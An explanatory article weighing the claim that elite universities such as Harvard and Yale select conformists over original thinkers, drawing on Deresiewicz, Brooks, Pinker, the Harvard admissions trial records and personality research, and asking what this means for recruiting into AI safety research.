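# Do elite universities select for conformity over originality, and does it matter for AI safety recruitment?

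## What is the argument that elite selection favours conformists?

An elite university admits a small share of its applicants and grants prestigious degrees. In the United States, where most of this debate takes place, the usual examples are Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Stanford. These universities use holistic admissions, in which officers judge grades, test scores, activities, essays and character together. Critics have long objected that this process favours the children of the rich. Some also object that it favours diligent, cautious young people who are good at giving adults what they want over those who would rather go their own way.

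That objection matters to anyone who hires from these universities, and especially to those hiring for AI safety, a young field of research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers often describe the field as preparadigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on its basic problems, methods and standards of success. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences mature. Such a field seems to need people who can think of new approaches, and if elite universities have screened those people out, AI safety may be recruiting from the wrong pool.

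In this debate, conformity means the tendency to adopt the goals, methods and opinions that one's surroundings reward, and originality means the tendency to produce ideas that are both new and useful. The same person can have both tendencies. A mathematician can dress, vote and plan her career as her classmates do and still prove theorems that nobody expected. Personality psychologists usually work with broader traits, and the two that come up most here are conscientiousness (being organised, diligent and dutiful) and openness to experience (curiosity, imagination and an interest in new ideas). Conscientiousness also differs from conformity, because someone can work dutifully for ten years on a project that all his friends think is mad.

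### What Deresiewicz saw at Yale

The fullest version of the argument comes from William Deresiewicz, a literary critic who spent 24 years in the Ivy League, according to The New York Review of Books. He studied at Columbia and then taught English at Yale for ten years. Yale had recently refused him tenure when he published *The Disadvantages of an Elite Education* (2008) in The American Scholar. He developed the argument in a lecture to first-year cadets at West Point, which the same magazine printed as *Solitude and Leadership* (2010), and then in a book, *Excellent Sheep* (2014). An excerpt from the book, *Don't Send Your Kid to the Ivy League* (2014), was reportedly The New Republic's most widely read piece ever.

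Much of this writing concerns class and inequality, but the part about conformity starts with admissions. In the New Republic excerpt, Deresiewicz describes a day in the spring of 2008 when he was the faculty representative on a Yale admissions committee considering applicants from eastern Pennsylvania. The office had given each applicant a score from one to four, calculated from test results, grades, class rank, numerical ratings of recommendation letters, and codes for such things as alumni parents. Applicants with a one were already in. Those with a three or four stood a chance only as special cases, such as nationally ranked athletes or the children of very rich donors, so the committee spent its day on the twos. An applicant with only five or six extracurricular activities was in trouble. Deresiewicz told the West Point cadets that successful applicants usually had ten or twelve.

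His account of that day only partly supports the argument. The committee usually turned down twos who had only the numbers and the résumé, with remarks such as "no spark", and it found one applicant with a huge pile of activities and nine letters of recommendation "too intense". So diligence alone did not get a borderline applicant into Yale, though it was necessary to be considered at all. Swan's (2015) *Losing Oneself and Manufacturing Bureaucracy in Contemporary Elite American Higher Education* quotes at length a passage from the book that supports the argument better than the committee story does. In it, Deresiewicz writes that colleges now look for "well-lopsided" students, who are outstanding at one or two things and very good at everything else, so a teenager who wants only to write poetry or computer code must still take calculus and get an A in it.

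People who neglect what bores them therefore lose out. In the 2008 essay, Deresiewicz guesses that some of them go to less prestigious colleges. Some students there, he writes, are like students at Harvard or Yale, only less gifted or driven, but others are there because they have a more independent spirit and could not be bothered to give everything in every class.

### Never having failed

He attributes the caution he saw to admission standards, which are now so high that anyone who gets in has, in effect, never experienced anything but success. He argues that these students build their sense of who they are on succeeding, so falling short threatens much more than a grade, and they arrange their lives to avoid it. The result, in his phrase, is "a violent aversion to risk". He contrasts this with his own experience. The first time he did badly in a test, he no longer knew who he was, but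 the second time was easier because he had started to learn that failure is not the end of the world.

The argument relies mostly on two anecdotes. A student at Pomona, a selective college in California, told him that she had no time to think about what she was studying. When he asked whether she had considered not trying for an A in every class, she looked at him as if he had suggested something indecent. Two graduate students, one from Yale and one from Harvard, told him that their college friends who tried to write poetry gave up within a year or two, while people they knew from less prestigious colleges were still writing it.

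Deresiewicz himself gives a reason to expect elite students to take more risks. They tend to graduate with less debt and can more often live on family money for a while, so failure would hurt them less. He also notes that they consider it glamorous to drop out and found the next Facebook, but ludicrous to graduate and become a social worker. Founding a company is one of the riskiest careers, so his students seem to be avoiding risks their peers would not admire more than they are avoiding risk in general. That behaviour is closer to conformity than to timidity.

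In his West Point lecture, Deresiewicz also explains where original ideas come from. He says that his first thought is always someone else's, and that he reaches an idea of his own only by staying with a question for a long time, making mistakes and throwing things away. He argues that students with a dozen activities have no time for this. They learn to answer questions and meet goals but cannot come up with their own, and large organisations then promote them for keeping the routine going. This is the closest he comes in his writing on the subject to the worry about a preparadigmatic field, where somebody has to work out which questions to ask.

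### What kind of evidence this is

Deresiewicz's argument rests entirely on teaching and conversation. He did not test students for originality or willingness to take risks, and he did not compare Yale students with similar people elsewhere. He explains in *Excellent Sheep Source Notes* that the book's quotations come from emails and conversations, used anonymously and with a few details changed. By 2014 he had heard from hundreds of young people, but he was known for a famous attack on elite colleges, so those who wrote to him were likely to agree with it.

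The phrase that gave the book its title shows how such material can become more definite when retold. In the 2008 essay, Deresiewicz describes telling a class on the literature of friendship that an intellectual life needs solitude. A student asked whether he was saying that they were all "just, like, really excellent sheep", and in the essay he answers that he does not know. In the lecture a year later, he turned her question into a description, saying that his students were excellent sheep, as one of them had put it herself.

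The book's notes cite a tally of the most popular majors at top colleges in 1995 and 2013. Around 2010, about a third of graduates at several of these universities were going into finance or consulting. These figures show that many elite students make the same choice, which fits the charge of conformity, but good pay would explain that choice as well as fear does, and the figures are not evidence that these students lack ideas.

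Deresiewicz compares campuses only casually. In the excerpt, he states without evidence that students at less prestigious colleges are apt to be more curious and more open. In the 2008 essay, he describes a friend at the University of Connecticut, a public university, complaining that his own students do not think for themselves. Deresiewicz replied that Yale students do, but only because they know their teachers want them to. This reply makes his claim hard to test, because he treats even independent thinking at Yale as a form of obedience.

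He told Salon (2014) that he did not mean to sort every student into sheep and non-sheep, and said in the Harvard Gazette's *Leaders or followers?* that his real targets were the schools that set the criteria and the parents who push their children to meet them. Several Harvard professors still thought his portrait was a caricature, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote a rebuttal.

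### Brooks, before and after

The journalist David Brooks described much the same students seven years before the first of these essays. For *The Organization Kid* (2001), an article in The Atlantic, he talked to undergraduates at Princeton and then visited other top universities. He interviewed about 100 students and 25 faculty members and administrators over four months, according to Seattle Pacific University's *Engineered for Success*. His research was more systematic than anything in Deresiewicz, though Princeton's faculty had picked the first few dozen students for him. Robert Wuthnow, a Princeton sociologist, told him that students were "eager to conform". Fred Hargadon, the dean of admissions, cited a 1966 booklet that distinguished students who arrive in a "poetic" frame of mind from those who arrive in a "prudential" one, and said that more were now prudential.

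Brooks returned to the subject in *How the Ivy League Broke America* (2024), again in The Atlantic, and repeated the main points in a talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *How academia can help America heal* (2026). His chief complaint is now that universities overrate intelligence. He also says that grades show who is persistent, self-disciplined and compliant but reveal little about creativity or courage. As evidence he cites the psychologist Lewis Terman, who from the 1920s followed roughly 1,500 children with high IQs, none of whom won a Nobel Prize. This is weak evidence, because Nobel laureates are so rare that a group of 1,500 would probably contain none even if its members had a hundred times the ordinary chance of winning.

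Brooks and Deresiewicz also make different complaints. Brooks's point about grades supports the claim that selection ignores originality, which would leave the share of original people roughly unchanged. If one applicant in a hundred is highly original, about one admitted student in a hundred would be too. The share falls only if original applicants do worse on the things that selection does measure. Deresiewicz needs this stronger claim, and he makes it outright in the excerpt, writing that selection by grades and activities more often benefits "the faithful drudge than the original mind".

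### Selection or training

Conformity among elite students could be a selection effect, present before admission, or a training effect, produced by the university. Deresiewicz moves between the two, sometimes within a paragraph. He writes that his students had turned themselves into hoop-jumpers long before they reached college, which is selection. But he also writes that the system "manufactures" timid students, which covers both effects because he counts parents, private schools and tutors as part of the system along with the colleges. One letter he quotes is about training alone, since it concerns a student of the kind that elite admissions supposedly keep out. A young woman wrote that her boyfriend had spent most of his time before college reading and writing short stories, but three years into Yale he was thumbing through the first and last chapters of books so that he could talk about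 them.

One reviewer, Nathan Harden, suspects in *Ovine Studies* that Ivy League universities reflect their students' culture as much as they shape it. Brooks's 2001 article raises the possibility that neither effect is at work. He attributed the students' deference to the way adults had raised their whole generation, and cited national surveys in which ordinary teenagers also came out as rule-followers who accepted authority. If he is right, Princeton students may have been deferential because of the generation they belonged to.

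These explanations lead to different advice for recruiters. If admission selects for caution, it makes sense to try other campuses. If four years at Yale make students cautious, the same students are worth reaching in their first term. If everyone of that age is equally cautious, switching campuses won't help.

### The four claims

AI safety groups recruit at elite universities because many people in the field think a few individuals do most of the valuable work. They also think these people are concentrated at those universities, where admissions offices have already done much of the searching for them.

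To show that this is a mistake, a critic has to establish four separate things:

1. Admission to elite universities rewards conformist traits.
2. Those traits go with less originality.
3. A preparadigmatic field needs originality more than it needs what elite students offer.
4. Recruiters could find better people elsewhere.

Deresiewicz argues for the first two claims and does not discuss AI safety. Any of the four could be false even if the other three are true.

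The complaint about admissions could be wrong even if conformists are less original and the field badly needs original people. Elite students might be no more conformist than anyone else, because the officers who read their files were looking for "spark" and often found it.

Another possibility is that admission does reward people who please their teachers and finish their homework, but that these people have as many new ideas as everyone else. Getting an A in a dull calculus course takes diligence. Psychologists would have to study whether it also takes a lack of imagination, because Deresiewicz's anecdotes are not enough to settle that.

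Elite students could also be less original without this mattering much. Even a field without settled methods has experiments to run, code to check and papers to write, and a few people with new ideas may be able to keep many fast, reliable colleagues busy. How much originality the work needs, and from how many people, depends on the field and not on the universities.

The last claim can fail even if the earlier ones hold, because recruiters also have to be able to find these people. Deresiewicz imagines independent spirits at less prestigious colleges who "just sat in their room", reading and writing in their journals, which would give a recruiter little evidence to judge them by. They may be numerous in total but thinly spread over hundreds of campuses. Brooks cites a study of 28,000 students in which those from higher-ranked universities did only slightly better on consulting projects.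 By one calculation, a Yale student would outperform one from Cleveland State by about 1.9 percent. This is a reason to take other campuses seriously when recruiting for ordinary professional work. But the figure is an average, and recruiters who believe that a few people do most of the good work care about exceptional candidates.

Recruiters might also do better outside the elite universities for reasons unrelated to conformity. Deresiewicz complained to the Harvard Gazette that admission passes over clever students who cannot afford expert help with their applications. If there are many such students, a recruiter who looked beyond the elite universities would find good people.

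## What do selective universities actually select for?

Deresiewicz described one day with one committee at Yale. We have much fuller evidence for Harvard, because Students for Fair Admissions sued the university in 2014 for allegedly discriminating against Asian American applicants. Harvard had to hand over its instructions to admissions officers and its records on more than 150,000 domestic applicants to the classes graduating between 2014 and 2019. It won at trial, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2023. The records cover roughly the years when Deresiewicz was writing about elite students, so they are well suited to checking whether admission rewards conformist traits.

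### How Harvard rated an applicant

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) described Harvard's admissions procedure in its findings. Applicants submit test scores, a school transcript, a list of activities, essays, and letters from teachers and a school counsellor. Some add samples of academic or artistic work, which Harvard professors may look at. Most applicants also have an interview with a local Harvard graduate. An admissions officer responsible for the applicant's school then reads the file and gives four "profile" ratings, ratings for the letters, and an overall rating. The ratings run from 1, the best, to 4. Officers use 5 and 6 for weaknesses or special circumstances, such as family duties that leave a student no time for activities.

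| Profile rating | To get a 1 | To get a 2 | To get a 4 | Applicants with a 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Usually near-perfect grades and scores, plus unusual creativity and possibly original scholarship | Superb grades and SAT section scores in the mid to high 700s | Respectable grades and SAT section scores in the low to mid 600s | 42% |
| Extracurricular | National-level, professional or other truly unusual achievement | Strong contribution at school, such as being class president, or local or regional recognition | Little or no participation | 24% |
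| Personal | "Outstanding" qualities | "Very strong" qualities | "Bland or somewhat negative or immature" | 21% |
| Athletic | Recruitment by a Harvard team | Strong contribution to school sport | Little or no participation | 10% |

If the file looks promising, a second, usually more senior officer reads it too. A regional subcommittee then discusses the applicants, with the first reader arguing for those they have read, and recommends some to the full committee. All forty officers meet to make the final decisions by majority vote. They do not use a formula, and if they admit too many people, they go back through the list and remove some.

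Under these instructions, an applicant who works hard and gets superb marks can expect an academic 2, but a 1 usually requires creativity as well. Harvard's admissions officers used the phrase "standard strong" for applicants with good credentials but nothing that made them stand out. In a sample of a tenth of the applicants to the class of 2018, they wrote it on 255 files, and Harvard admitted none of those applicants. The Yale committee that turned down borderline applicants for having "no spark" was apparently following a common practice.

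### What got people in

*Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2019), co-written by the plaintiffs' expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, gives the admission rate for each academic rating. Among applicants with no special connection to the university, Harvard admitted about 66 percent of those with an academic 1, 10 percent of those with a 2, 2.4 percent of those with a 3 and 0.02 percent of those with a 4. Mediocre academic records therefore ruled applicants out almost completely, but most applicants with excellent records, rated 2, were also rejected.

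Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, argued that non-academic qualities did more than academic ones to decide who got in. In *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* (2018), he compared the ratings using pseudo R², a statistic between 0 and 1 that measures how well a model fits the actual decisions. A model using only the academic rating scored 0.09. Models using only the extracurricular, athletic or personal rating scored 0.09, 0.08 and 0.20 respectively, and a model using all three scored 0.32. Card's explanation was that academic excellence is too common among Harvard applicants to set anyone apart.

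That is a reasonable explanation, but Card's figures don't show that Harvard cared little about academic work. A requirement that nearly every serious contender meets can't do much to separate them, however strict it is. Card also compared three ratings combined with the academic rating alone. Individually, the activities rating predicted admission no better than the academic rating did, and only the personal rating was clearly better.

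The personal rating also fits Deresiewicz's complaint best. The court listed integrity, helpfulness, courage, kindness, self-confidence, leadership, maturity and grit among the qualities that might count towards it. Officers had to infer these from essays, teachers' letters and interview reports, so teenagers whom adults liked had a real advantage that brilliant but sullen ones probably lacked. But courage and self-confidence hardly suggest conformity, and there is some doubt about what the rating measured. Arcidiacono and colleagues left it out of their model because they found signs that officers gave better personal ratings to applicants whom Harvard already preferred, including the children of its graduates. If so, some of the rating's apparent effect on admission came from decisions that officers were already inclined to make.

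Harvard also favored applicants who were good at several things. Card calculated that about 7 percent of applicants had a high rating (1 or 2) on at least three of the four profile ratings, and that they made up 46 percent of those admitted. The 73 percent of applicants with at most one high rating made up 15 percent. An applicant with three or four high ratings was about thirty times as likely to get in as one with at most one.

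Some students got in with a single great talent. Card classed 12 percent of admitted students as "one-dimensional stars", who had a 1 on one rating and fewer than three ratings of 2 or better. But recruited athletes, who made up about 10 percent of admitted students, have an athletic 1 by definition, and their other ratings were mostly weak. Many of Card's stars were therefore probably recruited athletes, and few can have been young people obsessed with mathematics.

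The independent spirits whom Deresiewicz imagined sitting in their rooms would have fared worst under Harvard's ratings. Unless they had family duties or a similar excuse, they would have received an extracurricular 4, for "little or no participation". Fewer than 1 percent of the students whom Harvard admitted without a special connection had a 4 on their academic, extracurricular or personal rating. Sport was optional, since 39 percent of the same students had an athletic 4 or worse. A solitary teenager could still get in by winning a national prize for her stories, or by sending in work that impressed a professor. So Harvard did reward originality, but usually only if an adult had recognised it before the applicant turned 18.

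All of this applies mainly to applicants without connections. Arcidiacono and colleagues also studied recruited athletes, children of Harvard graduates (legacies), children of faculty and staff, and people on a special list that the dean kept, many from donor families. These groups made up 29 percent of admitted students. Harvard admitted 86 percent of recruited athletes and 33.6 percent of legacies, against about 5.5 percent of applicants with no connection. Recruited athletes with an academic rating of 4 had a better chance than unconnected applicants with a rating of 1. The economists estimate that only about a quarter of the white students admitted with a special connection would have got in without it.

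Being a legacy is not evidence of conformity or originality. A recruiter also cannot assume that a Harvard student was admitted for being more dutiful than other applicants, because she may have been admitted for her athletic ability.

The trial evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Deresiewicz makes. For most applicants, Harvard treated hard work at school and some involvement in organised activities as nearly compulsory, and it favoured those whom adults spoke well of. It then chose among them largely for distinction. This process would screen out people who refuse to do what bores them, but also many obedient students who don't stand out.

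### Grades and tests

School grades and admission tests both count towards the academic rating, but they measure rather different things. In the first study of *Why High School Grades Are Better Predictors of On-Time College Graduation*, Galla, Shulman and colleagues (2019) used a national sample of 47,303 students who had applied to college for the 2009/2010 academic year. A little more than 39 percent graduated within four years (Education Week, 2019). School grades predicted on-time graduation better than test scores did, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as whether the students' parents had degrees.

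In the second study, about 1,600 students at four public schools took computer-based tests of cognitive ability and of self-regulation, the ability to control one's attention and behaviour to reach a goal. Their admission test scores correlated closely with cognitive ability, while their grades correlated more with self-regulation. According to *Self-Control Outdoes Fluid Reasoning in Explaining Vocational and Academic Performance*, self-regulation accounted for 40 percent of the variation in grades but only 3 percent of the variation in SAT scores. For the ACT, the other main American admission test, *The ACT Predicts Academic Performance* cites a sample of 1,075 college students whose scores had a correlation of 0.77 with general cognitive ability.

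Selecting by grades favours conscientious people more than selecting by tests does, because teachers give marks for homework and class participation as well as for what students know. An admission test takes only a few hours, and how a candidate behaved in class doesn't affect the score. It doesn't follow that grades favour conformists, because a student with strong self-control may be using it to finish the assigned reading quickly and get back to a project of her own.

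The figures also come from ordinary schools, and they matter less at the very top. Card counted more than 8,000 domestic applicants with perfect grades for Harvard's class of 2019, to which the university admitted 1,756 people. When so many applicants have perfect grades, grades can rule out careless students but can't do much to rank the rest.

Most selective American universities stopped requiring test scores when the pandemic closed test centres in 2020, and the University of California stopped considering them at all in 2021. Other things being equal, removing tests makes admissions officers rely more on grades, activities, essays and letters, so applicants' self-regulation and adults' good opinion of them should count for more.

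Under a test-optional policy, a clever, bored student with high scores and patchy grades can still submit his scores, so the policy hurts him less than people often assume. It mainly helps applicants with excellent grades and lower scores, who can now withhold their scores. If a university ignores tests completely, the bored student loses his best evidence.

Several universities have since gone back to requiring tests. MIT did so in 2022, and Dartmouth, Yale, Brown and Harvard announced similar decisions in 2024, although Yale allowed applicants to send subject exam results instead. Princeton has said it will require scores again from students entering in 2028. These decisions should move selection partly back towards cognitive ability. They won't much help applicants who neglect their schoolwork, since an academic 2 at Harvard required superb grades as well as high scores.

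### Pinker's reply

In *The Trouble With Harvard*, his 2014 rebuttal of Deresiewicz in The New Republic, Steven Pinker argues that Harvard selects too little on academic grounds. He did not recognise his students in Deresiewicz's description of meek, incurious sheep, but it bothered him that his lecture hall was half empty a few weeks into each semester because students were busy with the same kinds of activities that had got them into Harvard.

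He blamed the admissions office. He wrote that it was "common knowledge" that Harvard chose at most 10 percent of its students on academic merit, that some people put the figure at 5 percent, and that it chose the rest for a mixture of other things, including sport, music, charity work and family connections. He wanted universities to rely on standardised tests instead. Those that did not want only top scorers could fill some places by score and the rest by lottery among qualified applicants, an idea he took from the writer Ron Unz.

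Pinker gave no source for his 5 to 10 percent and did not say what he meant by choosing someone on academic merit. The trial records allow a rough check. Fewer than 0.5 percent of applicants without special connections, or fewer than 800 people over six years, had an academic rating of 1. Harvard admitted about two thirds of them, and they made up less than 5 percent of the 11,132 students it admitted in that time. If Pinker meant students who got in almost entirely because of outstanding academic work, his lower figure is about right.

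The other 90 or 95 percent were not academically ordinary, though readers could easily take him to mean that they were. Among white students whom Harvard admitted without special connections, 89 percent had an academic rating of 1 or 2. Most of them had met a high academic standard and then competed on other criteria.

His remedy also has a practical problem. In the class of 2019 pool, 3,450 applicants had a perfect SAT math score and 2,741 had a perfect verbal score, while Harvard admitted only 1,756 people. Fewer must have had perfect scores on both, so Harvard could perhaps have filled most of a class from the very top of the range. But it would have been ranking people by one or two careless mistakes. Pinker's lottery would avoid this false precision, but Harvard would have to stop looking for the best applicants within the qualified group.

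A drawback that matters more for the argument about originality is that a purely test-based system would ignore the student's own research, the judgment of a professor who had read it, and everything else beyond near-perfect marks that could earn an academic 1. Pinker replies that high scorers do well in the arts as well as in science, and cites a long-running study of mathematically and verbally precocious teenagers. Ignoring the rest of the file loses little if test scores already identify the creative applicants, but otherwise his reform might make Harvard's students cleverer without making them more original.

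Pinker and Deresiewicz both object to the role of extracurricular activities in admissions. Deresiewicz thinks a dozen of them leave a teenager no time to think. Pinker tells of a professional who turned down an important assignment because she had to drive her son 45 minutes to a community centre, where he sorted old clothes to improve his application. Pinker also notes, awkwardly for Deresiewicz, that universities justify considering activities partly by their fear of admitting a class of sheep and grinds. If both men are right, a measure meant to keep out conformists has given conformists more requirements to meet.

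Harvard's instructions gave less credit for quantity than either of them supposes. Applicants who took part in many activities without distinction got an extracurricular rating of 3. But applicants couldn't know exactly where the cutoff was, so joining one more club was probably the safer choice for them.

### When character was meant to keep out scholars

Pinker also mentions the sociologist Jerome Karabel, who wrote The Chosen (2005), a history of admissions at Harvard, Yale and Princeton. At the start of the 1920s Harvard chose students mainly by exam, and a growing number of those who passed were Jewish. Its president, A. Lawrence Lowell, wanted to limit their number. The faculty would not accept an open quota, so in 1926 Harvard gave its admissions officers more freedom to judge "character", which they tended to see in Protestant boys from boarding schools but not in studious Jewish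 boys from city high schools.

An elite American university once deliberately preferred character to intellect, and wanted to keep out the hard-working strivers who did best in exams. Deresiewicz complains that the modern version of this system lets those strivers in. We can't infer what a rule does a century later from its origin, and admissions officers today are looking for other things. But judging character has always meant favouring the kinds of people they are comfortable with.

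The same suspicion was central to the lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts found that 22.6 percent of white applicants and 18 percent of Asian Americans had a strong personal rating (1 or 2) in a dataset that excluded recruited athletes, even though the Asian Americans had stronger academic and extracurricular ratings on average. The judge was not persuaded that prejudice explained the gap, but Arcidiacono disagreed. If admissions officers were mistaking quiet diligence for a lack of personality, the personal rating was penalising some of the people Deresiewicz accuses Harvard of favouring.

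### Other countries choose differently

Most of the debate about "excellent sheep" assumes the American admissions system. AI safety recruiters also meet graduates of Oxford and Cambridge, the French grandes écoles, the Indian Institutes of Technology and the leading Chinese universities, which select students in very different ways.

Applicants to Oxford and Cambridge choose a single subject and may apply to only one of the two universities in a given year. Many courses require a written test. Academics in the subject, who may later teach the applicants, then interview the stronger candidates, often by giving them an unfamiliar problem or passage to work through. School results have to be excellent, but rowing and volunteering count for little unless they relate to the course. Of all these systems, this process comes closest to watching someone think, but it also favours people who can think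 aloud in front of strangers, and it relies on the taste of a few academics.

In France, the usual route to a scientific grande école such as the École Polytechnique begins with two years of intensive preparatory classes after secondary school. Students then sit competitive written and oral examinations. Their rank decides which schools will take them, and extracurricular roles such as class president earn no credit. Teachers still have some influence because the preparatory classes choose their pupils largely by school marks and reports.

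The Indian Institutes of Technology rely even more on examinations. Candidates for their main undergraduate courses take a two-stage national exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The institutes allocate places by rank, with some reserved for disadvantaged castes and other groups. School marks serve only as a minimum requirement. China's national university entrance exam, the gaokao, covers Chinese, mathematics, a foreign language and several other subjects. For most candidates, the total score decides which universities they can enter, within quotas that differ by province.

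These examinations are close to what Pinker recommends, and they address part of Deresiewicz's complaint. A teenager who contradicts his teachers and has never joined a club can get into an Indian Institute of Technology, but he can't ignore the syllabus. He will probably spend years practising problems to which the examiners already know the answers. Preparing teenagers for the entrance exam is a major industry in the city of Kota, in Rajasthan. Candidates evidently still compete when activities aren't rewarded, but they do it by completing more practice papers.

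Such a system may well select for a kind of conformity, namely a willingness to work for years at a set task, but applicants have little need to please anyone. Deresiewicz's evidence from Yale hardly covers people like that. His complaint about "well-lopsided" students also doesn't apply to England, where teenagers usually study only three or four subjects after the age of 16. Someone who wants only to write poetry can give up mathematics then and still apply to study English at Oxford. In India, she could not get a place on an engineering course at one of the Institutes of Technology without mathematics, even if her poetry were excellent.

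## Do the traits that win admission go with less originality?

Harvard expected almost all applicants without connections to have excellent school records, which usually take both intelligence and diligence to earn. The critics are right only if intelligent or diligent people tend to be less original than others. Otherwise, a university can insist on both qualities without losing originality.

Psychologists usually express such links as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two qualities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no overall tendency to rise or fall together. A negative correlation means that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. Most of the correlations in this debate are below 0.3. If diligence and originality had a correlation of 0.2 and both followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people in the more diligent half of the population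 would also be in the more original half, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Researchers can be quite sure that a link of this size exists but still be unable to predict much about any one person.

### Who gets good grades

The standard evidence that schools reward conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dutiful, comes from the psychologist Arthur Poropat. His 2009 paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Five-Factor Model of Personality and Academic Performance*, combined many earlier studies, with total samples of up to about 70,000 people. *Other-rated personality and academic performance*, a later paper by Poropat, gives the main results. Conscientiousness had a correlation with academic performance of 0.21 at secondary school and 0.23 at university, compared with 0.24 and 0.23 for intelligence. Conscientiousness therefore predicted marks about as well as intelligence did.

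The link between conscientiousness and better marks was largely independent of intelligence. *Big Five personality traits and academic performance* (2022), a larger meta-analysis of 413,074 people in 267 samples, found almost the same correlation, 0.20.

These figures support the first half of the critics' argument, but Poropat's results for two other traits are harder for the critics to explain. Agreeableness had a correlation with performance of only 0.05 at secondary school and 0.06 at university. Agreeable people are warm, cooperative and accommodating, and they are more likely to do their homework as instructed, so the correlation should be higher if teachers gave good marks mainly to children who pleased them. Openness had higher correlations, at 0.12 and 0.07.

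More recently, researchers combined data on about 500,000 schoolchildren and corrected for the imprecision of personality questionnaires. They found that conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.28 with grades and 0.13 with standardised test scores. Openness had a correlation of 0.21 with grades and 0.22 with test scores. Selecting students by grades therefore gives some advantage to curious students as well as diligent ones.

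Most of these studies relied on people's descriptions of themselves. When someone else, such as a teacher, described the student, Poropat found substantially higher correlations for all five traits. He argues that people flatter themselves in questionnaires and that teachers can be better judges. Teachers may also overrate the character of their best students, which would raise the correlations too.

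### Which pupils do teachers like?

Selective universities also ask teachers for recommendation letters, so teachers' opinions of creative children matter. In the 1990s, psychologists asked college students how typical various personality traits were of a creative child. Elementary-school teachers then rated their favourite and least favourite pupils on the same traits. The least favourite pupils tended to fit the students' picture of a creative child, while the favourites tended not to.

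The teachers had nevertheless said that they enjoyed working with creative children. A second study suggested that teachers had a different kind of child in mind when they said "creative". Their favourite pupils fitted the teachers' own idea of creativity slightly better than their least favourite pupils did, though the difference could have been due to chance. Nobody tested whether any of these children had original ideas. The teachers may have disliked disruptive behaviour, which only some original children show.

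More recent research, reported by Education Week (2025), addresses the question more directly because the pupils did creative tasks. Teachers were more likely to see creativity in children who behaved well, came from richer homes, spoke English as their first language or were already labeled "gifted". Among pupils they considered "behaviorally at risk", teachers gave lower marks for originality to those who did better on the creative tasks.

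This is good evidence that some teachers overlook original troublemakers. A university that trusted those teachers' recommendation letters would overlook them too, and favour well-behaved children. But it would lose originality overall only if well-behaved children had fewer original ideas than badly behaved ones, and neither piece of research shows that they do.

### Architects with B averages

Critics of straight-A students often cite a study of architects by the psychologist Donald MacKinnon. Between 1957 and 1961, his institute at Berkeley gave 40 eminent American architects a long series of tests of ability, personality and values. All 40 were men, and they included Eero Saarinen, Louis Kahn and I. M. Pei. The researchers compared them with 85 less celebrated architects, some of whom had worked in the same firms.

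MacKinnon's team had editors of architectural journals and a separate panel of five architects rate each man's creativity, and the 40 men also ranked one another. Vartanian, Vartanian and colleagues (2016), in *Revered Today, Loved Tomorrow*, found that these judgments agreed well, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.80. They then compared the judgments with a survey, taken about fifty years later, in which members of the American Institute of Architects named their favourite buildings. Seven of the 40 had designed buildings on the list, and their creativity ratings had been far higher than those of the other 33. Popularity isn't the same as originality, but the judges were clearly responding to something more lasting than fashion.

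The evidence about grades is much thinner. *What Straight-A Students Get Wrong* (Grant, 2023) quotes MacKinnon as writing that the creative architects had earned about a B average at college. They could get an A in a course that interested them, but were willing to do no work in one that didn't. According to Deresiewicz, this kind of student loses out to the "well-lopsided" ones.

However, the men were 49 on average when they were studied, so most had been students before the Second World War. American colleges gave far fewer As then, and a B average was respectable. The grades are also from college, and we would need the men's high school grades to know how they would have fared as applicants. And architecture is partly an art, which matters when we look at the personalities of creative people.

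### What became of the valedictorians

Karen Arnold, an education researcher, and her colleague Terry Denny followed 81 top students who graduated from 33 Illinois high schools in 1981. Most were valedictorians, a title that usually goes to the student with the best grades in the final year. Arnold's chapter in Subotnik and Arnold (1994), a collection of long-term studies of gifted people, reports what the students were doing in their mid-twenties.

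They had continued to do very well in college, with an average grade of 3.6 out of 4. Three in five had taken degrees in business, engineering or science. When they left school, most had described their goals in terms of children, houses and financial security. Many told the interviewers that they weren't the cleverest students in their schools, and one described just knowing how to get good grades. Arnold concluded that the group was "practical and career-oriented, rather than creative and intellectually oriented".

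Some of this early picture was too gloomy. In 1988, only a fifth of the men were in graduate school, but Arnold (1995) reports in *Losing the Leaders* that 57 percent of the whole group eventually earned a graduate degree. By age 32, they included doctors, lawyers, professors, engineers, nurses and a farmer. Arnold still thought they were conventional. "They're not mold-breakers," she said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Study Tracks Success of High School Valedictorians*, adding that they had never devoted themselves passionately to a single subject.

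The study can't show whether top students lack originality, though people who think they do often cite it. The researchers did not measure creativity and, as Arnold points out, they had no comparison group of equally intelligent students with worse grades. The group they studied was also too small for a lack of mold-breakers to mean much, as with Terman's children and the Nobel Prize.

The valedictorians also went to colleges of every level of prestige, so they don't represent the students elite universities choose. Many of them sound like the applicants whom Harvard's admissions officers marked "standard strong" and then rejected. Arnold suspected that her sample also missed some of the most talented students, because they had left school early or put their effort into something outside it.

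One of her results suggests that ability still mattered among people with nearly identical grades. Her team divided 34 of the men into those with more and less ambitious careers. The best predictors of which group a man was in included his college admission test scores, a wish for prestige, and having had a relevant job as a student. But the sample was small, and an ambitious career at 26 is hardly a measure of originality.

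### Are creative people less conscientious?

The studies of valedictorians and teachers start with good students, while other psychologists have started with creative people and examined their personalities. The best-known review is a 1998 meta-analysis by Gregory Feist, summarized in *What are creative people like?*. Feist compared scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists.

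The critics' best evidence is Feist's overall conclusion that creative people were more open to new experiences, ambitious, self-confident, hostile and impulsive than others, and less conventional and less conscientious. The differences in openness and conscientiousness were among the largest.

The overall conclusion combines different results for the arts and the sciences. Artists were less conscientious than non-artists, but scientists were more conscientious than non-scientists. Pooling the two groups can make creative people look less conscientious overall, even though only the artists were. The pooled result doesn't show whether the most original scientists are more or less conscientious than their colleagues, or that being less conscientious helps them.

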